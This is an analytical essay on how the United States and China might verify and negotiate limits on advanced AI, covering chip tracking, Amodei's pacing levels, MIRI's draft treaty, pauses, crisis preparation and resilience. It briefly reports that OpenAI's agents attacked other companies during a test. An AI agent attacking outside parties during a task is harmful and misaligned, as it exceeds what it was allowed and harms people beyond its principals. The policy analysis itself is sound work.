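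People can reveal what instruments would miss, such as a secret project or false records. Whistleblowers need a safe way to report and protection afterwards, which California's SB 53 gives some employees of frontier developers. Reporting to a foreign inspector is riskier. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A treaty could oblige its parties to let inspectors interview engineers in private, but engineers in China or the United States would still worry about being punished for talking.

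The methods differ in how soon governments could use them and in how much they expose. The times below are rough judgements based on how long it takes to train inspectors and design chips, and they assume governments start funding the work now.

| Method | Ready for use | What it reveals about the inspected side |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Now | Where large sites are and how much power they use |
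| Register of new chips | Within a year | Size of the chip stock, including military purchases |
| Visits to declared data centres | Within a year | Layout, security and sometimes customers |
| Location checks | Within a year for recent chips | The region where each chip is |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Now at home, uncertain abroad | Anything the person knows |
| External monitors and sealed computers | One to three years | Very little if they work, a great deal if someone breaks into them |
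| New security features in chips | Three years or more, then several more to replace old chips | Very little, with the same risk |

The verification methods that protect secrets best are the furthest from ready, so a government that wanted verification in 2027 would have to accept visits by foreign inspectors to some of its most valuable buildings. States have accepted such visits before, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Soviet inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a rocket factory in Utah, while Americans did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. They could measure and sometimes scan what left the factory, but had no right to wander around inside.

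False alarms are a further difficulty. If inspectors check a thousand data centres every month with a method that wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time, they will accuse ten innocent operators a month. The parties would need a second, independent check before anyone reacted. If the lead is three to seven months, a violation that takes two months to detect and another two to confirm could use up most of it.

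## Proposed steps from partial cooperation to a wider agreement

Inspectors need an agreed limit to check compliance against, and neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed one to the other. Several groups have worked out how the two governments might move from a hotline and voluntary pledges to such a limit. They disagree mainly about whether to begin with easy promises, stop development before negotiating, or prepare for a crisis that changes everyone's mind.

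### Amodei's four levels

Amodei does not insist on the order of the three steps in his September plan, but the first, embedded evaluators, is the only one a lab can take without anyone else's consent. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the plan can fail even at this step. Amodei took the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. There is no such penalty for a lab that ignores its evaluators.

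For the last step, coordination with authoritarian governments, Amodei describes four levels of international agreement, each harder to reach than the one before. The costs and obstacles in this table are rough judgements.

| Level | What each side gives up | How it could begin | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses | Almost nothing it wants to keep | A joint statement by the two presidents | Nobody checks whether labs enforce it |
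| Common testing before release | Some time and some secrecy | Both governments run the same tests on a public model | Testers need access to unreleased models |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Part of the leader's growing advantage | A waiting period in one country's law that lengthens if the other adopts one | Only people inside a lab can see a breach |
| Full pacing or a pause | The chance to pull ahead, and much revenue | A short pause that continues only if the other side joins | Each side suspects a secret project |

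Amodei's example of a dangerous use is producing biological weapons, or allowing users to do so, ABC News reports. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids states to develop them, so the new duty would be to stop private users. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that the two governments build on their agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons by extending the principle to biological threats that AI makes worse. This is a sensible place to start, since an engineered disease would threaten both countries. But an easy commitment may not lead to harder ones. The two governments made the nuclear statement in November 2024 and have published no limit on AI development since.

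Common testing, possibly through a global standards body, would require much more trust. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, which would include Chinese testers, from its two newest frontier models. It also mentions a report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. Chinese officials who read that would hesitate to let Americans measure how well a Chinese model can hack. Each government could test its own models by a shared method and send the other the results, but each would then have to trust the other to report them honestly.

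If the two sides trusted a common test, they could use it to trigger the next level. For example, a speed limit might take effect once any model passed an agreed test of its ability to do AI research without people. Without such a test, they would have to argue about when recursive self-improvement had begun, which would be hard to pinpoint because AI is taking over research gradually.

### How far the missile analogy holds

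Amodei thinks the leading country would lose little by accepting a speed limit on advanced AI. He compares it to Cold War treaties under which a cap on missiles "limited the potential for destruction while preserving each country's deterrent". In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of ballistic missile launchers each had. In 1991 they agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. A country that could already destroy its enemy after suffering a first strike gained little from another thousand warheads, so it could safely give them up.

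A speed limit on both sides would also leave the leader in front. Suppose that AI systems speed up AI research until progress is four times as fast as today, and that China is five months behind the United States. The American lead is then worth 20 months of progress at today's pace. If both countries limit progress to twice today's pace, the lead is worth 10 months, and China has less reason to fear what the United States might do with it.

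Whether the United States has given up "relatively little", in Amodei's words, depends on how much the other ten months were worth. Extra missiles stop mattering once a country has enough of them. Nobody has identified a similar point for AI, and people who expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power believe the last few months of a lead would matter most.

NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, rejects the comparison altogether. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology and says countries compete over the computing power, chip factories and talent needed for it. It argues that treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap is a category error. The paper adds that China is behind in several critical areas and gains if everyone else slows down while China speeds up.

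Inspectors can count chips, so the first objection is too broad, although it does apply to algorithms. The second objection is stronger against a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement than against a cap on chips, because the limit would at first restrict only the country whose models could already do AI research. China could sign without slowing down until its own models caught up. In the meantime, American negotiators would probably want something in return, such as access to Chinese data centres.

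The choice of what to count also matters, as the missile treaties show. The 1972 agreement froze the number of launchers but did not limit warheads, and over the following decade both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. A cap on pretraining alone would similarly give labs a reason to do more reinforcement learning.

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, also finds traditional arms control badly suited to AGI. One of its alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. Separating them would be hard while armies and companies use the same models.

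### What the draft treaty would require

MIRI's draft describes a possible end point that goes well beyond Amodei's speed limit. The draft is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues treat its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
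| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared and monitored building. Owners could still use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so someone who stayed below the registration limit could make little progress.

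Better algorithms would weaken this arrangement. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold a year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a lab could do it without seeking approval. At Epoch AI's more recent estimate of sixfold a year, the same drop would take about two and a half years. The draft therefore restricts research too. Governments would interview researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Enforcing the restrictions may be manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, by a rough count from 2025.

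The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would handle the details, and its director could tighten a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The vetoes weaken surprise inspections. A country has 24 hours to open a suspected site once the council calls for an inspection, but the council must agree unanimously. As long as the United States and China are its only members, either can block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this mechanism, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even so, no country has ever requested an inspection under that rule. Under the AI draft, each power would have to rely on its own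 spies when the other blocked an inspection.

### Countries that stay out or leave

Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join the agreement if the United States and China lead. Exporters would normally sell chips only to members, but non-members might still rent computing power in a member's monitored data centres.

If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its systems, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacking state would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. Members would promise in advance not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules, but non-signatories would not be bound by that promise, and several possible non-signatories have nuclear weapons. This part of the draft therefore carries the same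 risk of escalation as any other threat of sabotage.

A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it then raced to develop advanced AI, it would remain open to attack. Scher and colleagues admit that this is hard to enforce and point to North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that wary governments could fit chips with switches that let each power shut down the other's clusters. China's alarm about possible back doors in Nvidia's chips suggests it would object to this proposal.

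The United States would give up more than China by signing, because it would stop with a lead that it could no longer extend. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but still favor the treaty, because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Leaders who put the risk far lower would think the United States was giving up too much, and most of the argument for the treaty depends on how high the risk is estimated to be.

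### Six stages, and where they stop

The draft comes with one possible path towards it, in six stages. Governments have so far taken parts of the first two:

| Stage | What governments would do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a joint declaration, promise not to be first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and start research on verification | The presidents have spoken about human control, but have announced no promise on cyberattacks |
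| 2 | Open secure channels, disclose important AI systems to each other once a year, and announce large training runs in advance | The two sides have agreed on an incident channel, but no disclosures |
| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them | Not begun |
| 4 | Put the treaty into force | Not begun |
| 5 | Use the time to solve alignment and prepare society | Not begun as a joint effort |
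| 6 | Build superintelligence with safeguards | Not begun |

Advance notice of large training runs looks like the smallest remaining concession. It would reveal a date and a rough scale, which a rival can often estimate anyway, and Russia and the United States already exchange similar notices about missile launches. The notices would also give officials on both sides a reason to talk every few weeks.

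Stage three is the likely sticking point because it is the first that requires governments to negotiate away something they want. Scher and colleagues expect governments to take more demanding steps as political will grows. They list steps for a government that is already convinced, but they don't explain how it would become convinced.

### Pausing before negotiating

The AI Futures Project would have the United States move first and make a sacrifice at the start, with the immediate pause that Lifland recommends. The United States would then try to negotiate a slowdown under either the group's own Plan A or Plan S, the MIRI draft. Plan B would begin only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. American labs would then resume work slowly while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

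The United States has stopped weapons activities before a treaty required it to. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests, after five years of unsuccessful talks. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons unilaterally, and most of the world agreed to ban them in 1972.

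Foreign governments could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, and the three original signatories of the Partial Test Ban Treaty complied with it. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. An AI training run is easier to hide than a nuclear explosion, but probably harder to hide than a laboratory growing bacteria.

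The plan's other weakness is that negotiations could outlast the pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, while the 1991 missile treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. A Chinese government that wanted to race would have reason to negotiate slowly, since each month of talks would give its labs more time to catch up.

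The United States could limit how much of its lead it loses by announcing a two-month pause and extending it only if China took a step that a country trying to win the race would dislike, such as stopping its largest training runs and admitting inspectors to the sites. If the American lead was five months and China refused, the United States would resume with a lead of three months and a better idea of China's intentions. The two-month loss would matter, but it would be much smaller than the loss from an open-ended pause.

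### Whether a domestic slowdown is enough

Lifland's dispute with Amodei is partly over what Amodei believes. Amodei's November essay says little about international coordination. Lifland infers from this that Amodei expects a domestic slowdown to make the risks very small, but acknowledges that Amodei never says so outright. Global coordination was the third step of the September plan, so the essay may say little about it because Amodei was writing only about American law.

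The American lead over China is too short to give Amodei the extra year or two he wants for alignment work. The rest of that time would have to come from slowing China down, through an agreement or export controls. A few extra months could still help, because alignment research might reduce the risk gradually.

Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough, because he does not think researchers are that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI helps with the research. Amodei puts more weight on how carefully companies train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Neither man can prove his estimate of how hard alignment is. If it turns out to be hard, a government that raced may not get another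 chance, so losing some time by slowing down unnecessarily is the smaller risk. That favours planning for the longer period, unless the delay lets someone more reckless take the lead.

They also disagree about methods. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model that presents an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects endless arguments over its use, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them. He sees more promise in capping the computing power that labs may devote to AI research. A cap requires fewer judgements about particular models, although inspectors would have to tell research apart from ordinary use.

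In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wants labs to stop altogether. He compares them to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50 km/h, but he changed that to 85 after seeing the 14-day waiting period. If six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, the waiting periods would total only 12 weeks.

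The comparison to driving in fog assumes that going slower does not help the driver see further. Amodei thinks current models are full of information about what goes wrong in AI and how to prevent it, so researchers would learn more about the dangers as they went. A slowdown makes sense if he is right and the labs use the extra time to study those models. If they learn little, Häggström's advice is better.

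### Waiting for a crisis

A government could also accept that agreement is impossible for now and prepare for when it becomes possible. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a disaster can weaken opponents of regulation, speed up decisions and make cooperation look better than the alternative. They do not want a crisis, and they call this approach "explicitly second-best". But they expect a crisis to produce rules of some kind, and they want those rules to be good.

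Their most encouraging case is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than $2 trillion of assets. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination, governments set up the Financial Stability Board, and banking supervisors wrote the Basel III standards on how much capital banks must hold. It helped that all the major economies were suffering at once, experts understood how the crisis spread, and central banks and finance ministries already existed. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

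The Basel III banking standards have no legal force until governments write them into their own laws, which most large economies have done. An AI agreement could work the same way, with the United States and China each passing a similar law without signing anything binding. Either could then repeal its law without breaking a promise to the other, so the arrangement would be easier to start than a treaty but also easier to leave.

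In the WannaCry attack of May 2017, attackers used malicious software to lock more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demand ransom. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A researcher stopped the software's spread by buying an internet domain name. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but international rules changed very little, because no institution had the authority or a prepared plan.

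The deaths caused by the COVID-19 pandemic were not enough to bring about strong international cooperation. The official count passed 7 million, and estimates of the true toll run from 19 to 36 million. Countries argued about the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and followed their own policies, and the World Health Organization could not compel them to cooperate. The pandemic agreement that followed left important commitments vague or non-binding.

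Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, all the major powers suffer alike, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions for coordination already exist. Three cases cannot establish this, especially since the researchers chose them knowing how they ended. Still, the pandemic is strong evidence that the scale of a disaster is not enough to make governments cooperate.

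### What to prepare

The main recommendation is to draft agreements in advance. American officials had an amendment on hydrofluorocarbons ready years before governments adopted one at Kigali in 2016. A draft agreement on AI would consist of separate parts, so that negotiators could choose those that suited a particular crisis. It would also set red lines, or risks deemed unacceptable, and reaching one would trigger an agreed response, such as a duty to report the threat. MIRI's draft could supply some of the parts, even for governments that would never accept all of it.

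Each government would decide in advance which events give it emergency powers to demand data or restrict an AI system, with courts to prevent abuse. AI companies would build in ways to shut their systems down quickly. The network of safety institutes would host teams of experts who could respond across borders. China is not in that network, so the teams would lack members from the country whose help they might need most. Wilkinson and colleagues also propose private channels between officials, joint exercises, and neutral hosting by middle powers such as Switzerland and Singapore.

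Nearly all of these steps would be useful even without a crisis, and most require no agreement between the United States and China. They could stall because governments rarely spend much on disasters that have not happened.

### The second half of 2026 as a test

Wilkinson and colleagues published their argument in March 2026, before the year's most serious incidents. No government accepted a binding limit in the ten weeks between OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had attacked other companies and the signing of the White House accord. During that time, however, labs promised to admit evaluators, leaders of 20 countries called for mandatory testing, and the United States and China agreed on an incident channel.

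The incident clearly influenced Amodei's call for pacing and the accord's clause on hacking. It explains less of the diplomacy, since the two governments must have begun arranging their talks before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

By the standards of the Chatham House paper, the attack was unlikely to produce a treaty. It did little damage, and one American company was responsible, so both China and other labs could easily see it as someone else's failure. No international body had the job of responding. Voluntary pledges and a hotline are roughly what the theory would predict from an incident of that size.

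But the theory is hard to disprove if its supporters can dismiss every crisis that doesn't lead to an agreement as too small. A fairer test would be an AI failure that halted payments or hospital services in both the United States and China, with a cause that both governments accepted. If that also produced only pledges, it would be strong evidence against the theory. If each government instead blamed the other and sped up its own programme, the crisis would have made agreement less likely.

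Scher and colleagues have a stronger objection to waiting. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so they want development to stop before anyone has trained such a model. Chips also become harder to track each year as they spread. Governments can write new rules after a crisis on the scale of a bank failure, but they could not do so after a permanent loss of control over AI. Preparing for a crisis therefore works best for misuse and moderate accidents, and worst for loss of control, which is the danger that most worries supporters of a treaty.

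### Building resilience first

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would start with society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them, for instance through well-maintained software, spare capacity in hospitals and early detection of new diseases. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a transformative technology like electricity. They expect its effects to arrive as fast as people and organisations change, which is usually slower than capabilities improve, and they make resilience the centre of their policy. In November 2026, writing with Rishi Bommasani, they put institutional reform and societal resilience first.

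A country can begin this work alone, without other governments' consent or any verification, and benefits from it whatever its rivals do. The work would also reduce the harm if an agreement later failed.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can keep up. They say some technologies favour the attacker, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI may be able to break into critical systems before their owners have secured them.

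The WannaCry attack gives both sides some support. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of the health service, had not installed it. A better-run health service would have avoided most of the damage, which is a good argument for institutional reform. But the attack also shows that a known flaw can go unrepaired for months when thousands of separate organisations must each install the fix, and attackers with AI may need far less than two months to exploit one.

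Much of the disagreement is about what happens when AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of superintelligence, argue that AI has to learn much of what it needs from use in the real world, which limits how fast it can improve. If that also holds for AI research, society will have time to adapt. However, slow adoption protects people only from harm that depends on adoption. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked other companies during a test, before any customer had used them.
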